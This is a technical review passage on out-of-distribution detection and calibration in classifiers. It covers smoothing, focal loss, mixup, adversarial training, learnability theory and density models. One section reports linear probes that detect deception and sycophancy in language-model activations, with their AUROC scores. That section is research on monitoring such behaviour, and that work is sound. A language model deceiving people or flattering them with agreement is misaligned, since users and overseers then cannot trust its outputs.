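Accepted errors rose from 168 without smoothing to 905 with the strongest smoothing, even though smoothing improved accuracy over the whole set. Normalising the logits after training greatly improved the ranking for the smoothed networks but made little difference for the network trained without smoothing.

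Every sketch belongs to a known class, so this test measures errors under a change of style, not the detection of new classes. Smoothing could still hurt detection, because it moved more of the unusual images into the highest-confidence group.

### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class:

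loss = -(1 - p)^γ log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class and γ is often 2. At p = 0.9, the factor is 0.01, so an example that the network already classifies well contributes very little. Zhan and colleagues note that focal loss was designed to focus training on hard examples, and that later work found better calibration as a side effect.

Focal loss improves calibration because its minimum is not at the true class probabilities. For the two Gaussian classes on the line and γ = 2, a classifier that can represent any function minimises focal loss with a confidence of about 0.68 at t = 1 and 0.974 at t = 5. Minimising cross-entropy gives the true probabilities, 0.881 and 0.99995. Real networks are often overconfident, so a loss that favours lower confidence can bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

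In this example, focal loss leaves the ranking unchanged because confidence still rises steadily with distance from the boundary. Confidence also still tends to 1, but the log-odds grow only about a third as fast far from the boundary. Any effect on detection must therefore come from the features a network learns under focal loss, which this example can't show. Genç and colleagues did not include focal loss in their comparison.

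### Mixup

Mixup trains on blends of two images,

x = λx₁ + (1 - λ)x₂,

and blends their labels in the same proportions. A mixture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 and 0.3. CutMix, a related method, pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels by area.

Suppose mixup blends the training points at -1 and +1 on the line in evenly spread proportions. The best linear classifier then has a weight of about 2.6 and a confidence of 0.93 at the training points. Its confidence rises to 0.999998 at x = 5. Every blend lies between the points it combines, so mixup provides no examples beyond the edge of the data.

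The evidence on whether mixup improves calibration is mixed. Valdenegro-Toro says experiments show that it does, but in Krumpl and colleagues' collection, the mixup network had a calibration error of 20.40%, compared with 3.62% for the original recipe. The variant RegMixup, which uses mixup only as an added regulariser, had an error of 2.94%. Training mostly on blended images may leave a network underconfident on ordinary ones.

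TorchVision 2, whose training recipe includes mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, had a calibration error of 41.27%. The network is wrong on only about 19% of images, so overconfidence can account for at most 19 of those 41 percentage points, and most of the error must come from underconfidence.

Lower confidence doesn't affect detection if inputs keep the same ranking, but these recipes also change the features. Krumpl and colleagues found that mixup made the feature vectors shorter, less spread out and confined to fewer effective dimensions, and that CutMix had slightly stronger effects. The TorchVision 2 recipe shrank the features much further and increased the share of activations close to zero more than a hundredfold.

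Pearce and colleagues argue that softmax confidence relies partly on unfamiliar images having shorter feature vectors than familiar ones. A recipe that shortens the feature vectors of familiar images can therefore remove much of this difference. The largest logits of familiar and unfamiliar images did overlap more with each successive recipe, which explains the rising false positive rates in the first detector column above. ReAct does worse for a related reason, because these recipes alter the pattern of high activations it relies on.

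### Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that raises the loss most, then trains the network to give the altered image its original label. ACET runs a similar search, but on noise images.

For the two Gaussian classes, an adversary that can move each input by up to ε towards the other class in effect moves the class centres from ±1 to ±(1 - ε). The best weight for a linear classifier falls from 2 to 2(1 - ε), which shrinks the logits. With ε = 0.5, the confidence is 0.731 at t = 1 and 0.993 at t = 5. The boundary and the ranking stay the same, but the classifier is underconfident on ordinary inputs. At ε = 1, the adversary can make the classes indistinguishable, and the best weight is zero.

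Image networks also lose accuracy. The table shows part of a series from Krumpl and colleagues. Strength is the maximum length of the change to the image, and AUROC is again averaged over all detectors and OOD sets.

| Strength | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.90 | 3.50 | 88.90 |
| 0.25 | 74.15 | 1.79 | 87.90 |
| 1 | 70.50 | 3.35 | 85.99 |
| 3 | 62.86 | 9.06 | 79.85 |

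In otherwise similar networks, weak adversarial training roughly halves the calibration error on familiar images but lowers the detection AUROC by a point. Stronger adversarial training worsens both calibration and detection.

Across all 56 networks, the rank correlation between calibration error and detection AUROC was only -0.17, and adversarial training accounted for most of it. Within the other groups of recipes, the two had little or no correlation. AugMix had both a low calibration error (1.88%) and a high AUROC.

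### Text classifiers and probes on language models

Most comparisons on text test whether a classifier still recognises its known classes when the writing changes, rather than whether it detects a new class. Few of them change only the training objective.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compare ordinary classifiers with generative ones, which learn the probability of a text given each class and then apply Bayes' rule. They tested both on CivilComments, a set of online comments. On the group of comments each handled worst, the generative classifier was 61.4% accurate and the ordinary one 53.3%. On comments from the training distribution, the generative classifier was less accurate, at 79.8% against 90.6%. The ordinary classifier was an encoder-only transformer and the generative one a Llama-style language model, so the comparison doesn't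 isolate the effect of the objective. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) cautions that generative classifiers do not automatically resist misleading cues that happen to go with a label in the training data.

A generative classifier wouldn't by itself be less confident far from the data, because Bayes' rule turns its densities back into an ordinary class posterior. But the densities could also serve as a separate out-of-distribution score.

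Linear probes allow a cleaner test. A probe is a linear classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to detect a property of the text, such as deception. Logistic regression fits the probe by minimising cross-entropy. The main alternative averages the activations for each class and uses the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction, without minimising a loss.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares the two methods on medical questions, using the same training data, test facts and layer for both. Their AUROC differed little for most styles of writing, but on the shorthand of clinical notes, the difference of means scored higher in all four language models tested, by 0.070 on average.

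The paper suggests that the penalty on large weights probably ties the logistic probe too closely to its textbook training examples. This explanation is doubtful, because a stronger penalty should bring the logistic probe closer to the difference-of-means probe. When the weights are very small, every example gets a probability near 0.5 and influences the weights about equally. For two classes of equal size, the logistic probe then points almost exactly along the difference of means.

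Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that no method of training probes was consistently best on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. When the probes averaged over all the words to detect high-stakes conversations in a new dataset, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774 and the difference of means had 0.737. When the probes read only the last word, the scores were 0.687 and 0.686. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, the best probe on new material used the difference of means and had an AUROC of 0.879.

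For deception, the difference of means scored highest (0.992) when the test data had the same format as the training data, and logistic regression scored highest (0.706) when the format differed. The comparison nearly isolates the effect of the objective, but the logistic probes used rescaled activations while the others used raw ones. Bajwa and Poesio also chose the layer based on how well the difference of means performed there.

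*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tests how well probes transfer from one language model to another. Difference-of-means probes transferred best, matching or beating logistic regression.

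## Can a classifier trained on known classes recognise unknown ones?

A classifier can recognise an unknown class only if the features it learned for the known classes also distinguish the unknown one. Ordinary training does nothing to ensure this, whichever loss it uses. Li and colleagues therefore argue that detectors built on such classifiers measure the wrong thing, since neither softmax confidence nor feature distance is the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Softmax confidence reflects doubt about which known label fits, while feature distance reflects how unusual the input's features are, and those features mostly describe differences between the known classes.

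Bayes' rule gives the odds of that as

π p_out(x) / [(1 - π) p_in(x)],

where π is the share of OOD inputs among those the classifier receives, and p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Labelled data provide information about p_in but none about π or p_out. A detector trained only on labelled data must therefore rely on some assumption about unfamiliar inputs, for example that their features will lie far from familiar ones.

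### Missing features and irrelevant ones

That assumption can fail badly. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It was about 95% accurate on those classes, but the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs. Confidence fails in the same way, because the logits depend only on the features. A small network trained on cars and trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks.

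To see how much information the features of larger networks contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet features from those of a particular OOD dataset. Unlike a real detector, this "oracle" was trained on examples from both. It still made errors on held-out images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the standard 1,000. Li and colleagues call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and a perfect score irreducible error. However, the result applies only to linear classifiers, and a nonlinear one might do better with the same features.

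Even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector may fail to use it. The Mahalanobis distance adds up differences over hundreds of directions, so a clear difference in a few of them can be obscured by the others. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the familiar and unfamiliar features combined, then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gave the best AUROC. This improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one vision transformer, the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs considerably worse.

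*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) reports a wider test of this kind of transfer, using 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. Detectors were fitted with OOD images, then tested either on other images from the same OOD dataset or on a dataset not used for fitting. The table gives AUROCs in per cent.

| Detector | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
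|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with nothing to fit | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| Linear, 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Linear, all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

When the dataset changed, the linear detector kept about a quarter of its gain over the fixed formula on ImageNet, but did worse than the formula on CIFAR-100. The detector had mostly learned to recognise a particular dataset, although the ImageNet result suggests that different OOD datasets share some useful directions.

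These results also make the oracle test harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues trained their oracle on the same OOD dataset they tested it on. The oracle's errors do reveal missing information, at least for linear detectors. But its successes may depend on cues such as the framing of the photographs, so its score is not a realistic target for a detector that has to handle new sources.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds to Li and colleagues and describes the two findings as complementary. Balachandran traced an AUROC of 0.326 on a document benchmark to a mistake in how the benchmark was built. Memos, the supposedly unknown class, had been in the training data. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911. An audit of 24 standard pairs of datasets found no sign of this mistake.

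After the correction, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels still did better than detectors without them, but the gap varied. For memos, the AUROCs were 0.985 with labels and 0.937 for the best detector. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, they were 0.882 and about 0.60.

### When doubt about the label misleads

Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier should be unsure which label to give them. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated these familiar images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks made the opposite error on pictures of striped textures. They were about as confident on these as on familiar images, so detection was close to chance.

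*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar confusion in networks trained with some wrong labels. Of their mistakes on images from known classes, 93.2% were made with low confidence. The scores for these mistakes overlapped with those for images from unknown classes, so a detector couldn't distinguish an unknown class from a known class the network had learned badly.

Li and colleagues tested softmax detectors on 14 networks and three out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the detectors accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. This average may overstate the problem on other benchmarks. For a ResNet-50 on iNaturalist photographs, scored by the largest logit, Li and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 70.0%, while Krumpl and colleagues reported 30.62%. The two studies may have used different photographs, or one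 may have counted accepted unfamiliar images as false positives while the other counted rejected familiar ones.

Their text experiment is weaker evidence. They trained a language model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions, but the same three labels apply to those pairs, so high confidence in a correct answer would be appropriate.

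### Do outliers, ensembles or scale solve the problem?

Li and colleagues also tested several common remedies, including adding the Mahalanobis score to softmax confidence. This helped on textures for some networks but not consistently elsewhere. The two scores use the same features, so combining them can't recover information that the features lack.

Outlier training gave more mixed results. A CIFAR-10 network trained to assign equal probability to every class on varied outlier photographs became better at detecting most new classes, but not handwritten digits. Its accuracy also fell by more than 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed, such as CIFAR-10 images with added noise. Training a network to give low confidence on a broad set of outliers can therefore make it worse at recognising known objects in unusual pictures.

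Li and colleagues then tried a reject class. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers, and tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice. A reject class can fail in this way, but they trained with only two kinds of outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues used a far more varied collection of outliers and found much broader improvements.

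The main problem for Bayesian methods and ensembles is that more training data from the known classes normally makes the plausible weights more similar, without making unfamiliar inputs any rarer. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a Gaussian over the last layer of a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of a single network. The problem affects any method whose uncertainty estimates come only from uncertainty about the weights of one fixed model.

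Detection improved only slowly with model size. The largest network tested, a ViT-G/14 vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD by the linear measure. At the usual threshold, 56.2% of those images were accepted as known classes based on its softmax confidence, compared with 77.4% for a ResNet-50. In separate tests, detection improved sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but that dataset contains the ImageNet-OOD images, so the classes were not new to those networks.

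### What should confidence be far from the data?

Suppose a classifier learns to distinguish fever from normal body temperature, and no patient in its training set has a temperature above 40°C. At 42°C, it should be very confident of fever, even though it has no nearby examples. A reading of 400°C means the thermometer is broken, so neither label makes sense. The training data alone don't determine where between these two readings the fever label stops making sense.

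Hein and colleagues call low confidence far from the training data "a minimal requirement for any classifier". A radial basis classifier meets this requirement and a ReLU network doesn't. But they also describe the softmax as the correct way to estimate the probability of each class given the input. For the two Gaussian classes on the line, the true probability of one class tends to 1 far from the data, so a classifier that estimated it perfectly would fail the requirement.

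The two standards depend on different assumptions about inputs far from the training data. High confidence at t = 50 is correct if every input belongs to one of the two classes and both classes keep their Gaussian shape that far out. Low confidence is a better choice if the classes may not keep that shape, or if some inputs belong to neither class.

The example with strays spread evenly between -10 and 10 shows how strong the first assumption is. If one input in a thousand is a stray, strays outnumber the data beyond about t = 5.1. If only one in a million is, they do so beyond about t = 6.5. Making strays a thousand times rarer moves this point by only 1.4 because the Gaussian tails shrink so quickly. High confidence is justified all the way out to 10 only if strays are absent or far rarer than one in a million.

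This favours Hein and colleagues' standard whenever a classifier may receive inputs from outside its known classes. For such an input, however, the chosen label has zero probability of being correct, not 1/K. A confidence of 1/K makes sense as the probability that the label is correct when the input belongs to one of the K known classes but nobody knows which.

It would also be a mistake for a classifier to have low confidence on everything outside its training set. Li and colleagues point out that a medical classifier should usually be able to classify images from a new hospital rather than flag them all as unfamiliar. They recommend first deciding whether the classifier should generalise to a change in the data or detect it.

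Both Hein and colleagues and Meinke and Hein avoid this choice in their outlier terms by assuming that known classes hardly ever appear where the outliers lie. This assumption is safe for noise, but it doesn't settle what the classifier should do with an unusual photograph.

### Can familiar examples be enough?

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. The paper defines the task as learnable if an algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any of its available decision rules can achieve as the training set grows. This must happen at a guaranteed rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions considered.

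When known and unknown inputs have overlapping distributions, a classifier cannot learn the best way to separate them from the known classes alone. Suppose known inputs follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and unknown inputs a Gaussian centred at 2, both with variance 1. If half of all inputs are unknown, the best rule rejects everything above 1. If one in ten is unknown, the best rule rejects only inputs above about 2.1. The known examples don't show which threshold to use, or even that unknown inputs tend to be larger.

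The general proof rests on a condition that any learnable task must satisfy. For every share α of unfamiliar inputs,

lowest total error = (1 - α) × lowest error on familiar inputs + α × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs.

With one known class, a rule that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and a rule that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar ones, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero. When the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no single rule avoids both kinds of error, so the left-hand side is positive and the condition fails.

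Detection can be unlearnable even when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of rules with limited flexibility that can accept infinitely many inputs, provided that for every input the set contains a rule that rejects it. If the number of possible inputs is finite, a sufficiently large network can succeed, because it could memorise the familiar inputs and reject everything else.

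Digital images technically meet this condition, but this helps little in practice. There are about 10 to the power 7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 intensity levels, so a detector that memorised its training set would reject almost every new photograph of a cat, even if cats were one of its known classes.

Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is learnable. If inputs are bounded and only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when each familiar distribution has a single rule that can be nearly optimal on it and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. It is learnable too, with suitable rules, when inputs are bounded and a minimum gap separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They conclude that far-OOD detection is learnable for images that differ clearly in both content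 and style, but leave near-OOD detection as an open question. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUROC, so the difficulty isn't only in choosing a threshold.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distribution of familiar inputs. Every row of the table assumes that familiar and unfamiliar inputs occupy separate regions.

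| Further assumption | Learnable if the sample size can vary? | Learnable with one sample size for every case? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum size | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| A smooth density for either kind of input | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| A convex familiar region and a continuous distribution | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

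If a gap of at least τ separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, a detector can accept every input within τ of a training example. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all familiar ones. A smooth density has a similar effect because it has to be low near the edge of its region, so few inputs of one kind lie close to the other.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 - α), where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. This bound is 25% when half the inputs are unfamiliar. Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that OOD detection is learnable whenever the candidate rules are simple enough for ordinary learning and one of them is perfect. In the counterexample, each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. However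 many familiar numbers the learner sees, infinitely many others could still be the exception.

The positive theorems apply only if their assumptions hold in the space where the detector measures distance. In Li and colleagues' three-class network, the features of cat and dog pictures overlapped heavily, so a guarantee that requires a gap between features would not apply. A cat picture and a dog picture may never be identical pixel for pixel, so a guarantee in pixel space might apply, but the gap could be so small that the detector would need an impractical number of examples.

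### Why a density model can prefer unfamiliar images

Another option is a generative model, which can estimate p_in directly instead of class probabilities. In principle, it could give a low score to any input that is rare in the training data, whatever the classes are.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this approach can fail. They trained three types of density model on CIFAR-10, and all three assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

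Image complexity seems to be part of the explanation. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images tend to get the highest likelihoods and complex ones the lowest. Correcting the likelihood for complexity produced detectors that matched or exceeded the best methods of the time. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the same pattern in several pairs of datasets, so it is not limited to house numbers.

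Li and colleagues add that even a perfect density model would not measure whether an input belongs to a known class. They give the example of a dataset with equal numbers of dogs and cats, divided into 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. Each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of the individual breeds would rate dogs as much more unusual than cats. This does not help to detect other animals.

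The Gaussians centred at 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for unfamiliar ones show the same problem. Ranking inputs by the true density of the familiar ones gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data very badly but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because it ranks inputs by how far to the right they are. Li and colleagues use this example to show that a better density model can be a worse detector. But if the unfamiliar inputs were centred at -2 instead, the shifted model's AUROC would drop to 0.079, while the true density would still give 0.855. The true density is therefore a sensible choice when nobody knows where unfamiliar inputs will appear.

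Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real features. As they made a Gaussian model of a ResNet-50's ImageNet features less accurate, it got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. A diffusion model, a newer type of image generator, detected iNaturalist photographs fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions despite having trained only on ImageNet.

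Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that density models using a likelihood ratio are a principled approach and not just a patch. These models compare the density of familiar data with that of a proxy for unfamiliar data. Bayes' rule supports this approach, because the odds at the start of this section depend on the ratio of the two densities. Stretching or relabelling the input scale changes each density but not their ratio. However, choosing a proxy again requires an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs will be like.

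### Supplying the missing features

In practice, classifiers often detect clearly different inputs, and the theorems about separated data help explain why they can. Pretraining can improve detection further by providing features that the labels alone would not require. Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps, but they don't think it solves the underlying problem. Valdenegro-Toro also believes a general solution is still far off.

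A classifier trained on images from a single domain, such as X-rays, may fail to recognise an unknown class even when it clearly differs from the known ones. Knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help the network distinguish diseases when every training image is an X-ray. *Domain Feature Collapse* proves that under idealised training, which keeps only the information needed for the labels, the features contain no information about the image's domain. Such a classifier could treat a holiday photograph as a familiar scan. Real training discards less information, and the paper extends its analysis to cases where only some of the domain information is lost.

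*Beyond the Class Subspace* addresses this loss by training the classifier with a pretrained network as its teacher. Averaged over eight single-domain benchmarks, a ResNet-50 using the Mahalanobis distance then accepted 13.94% of images from other domains as known, down from 25.55%. Detection of new classes within the same domain also improved, but the paper still describes that problem as "largely unsolved". Used alone as a detector, the teacher accepted 1.09% of images from other domains but 81.21% of those from new classes in the same domain.
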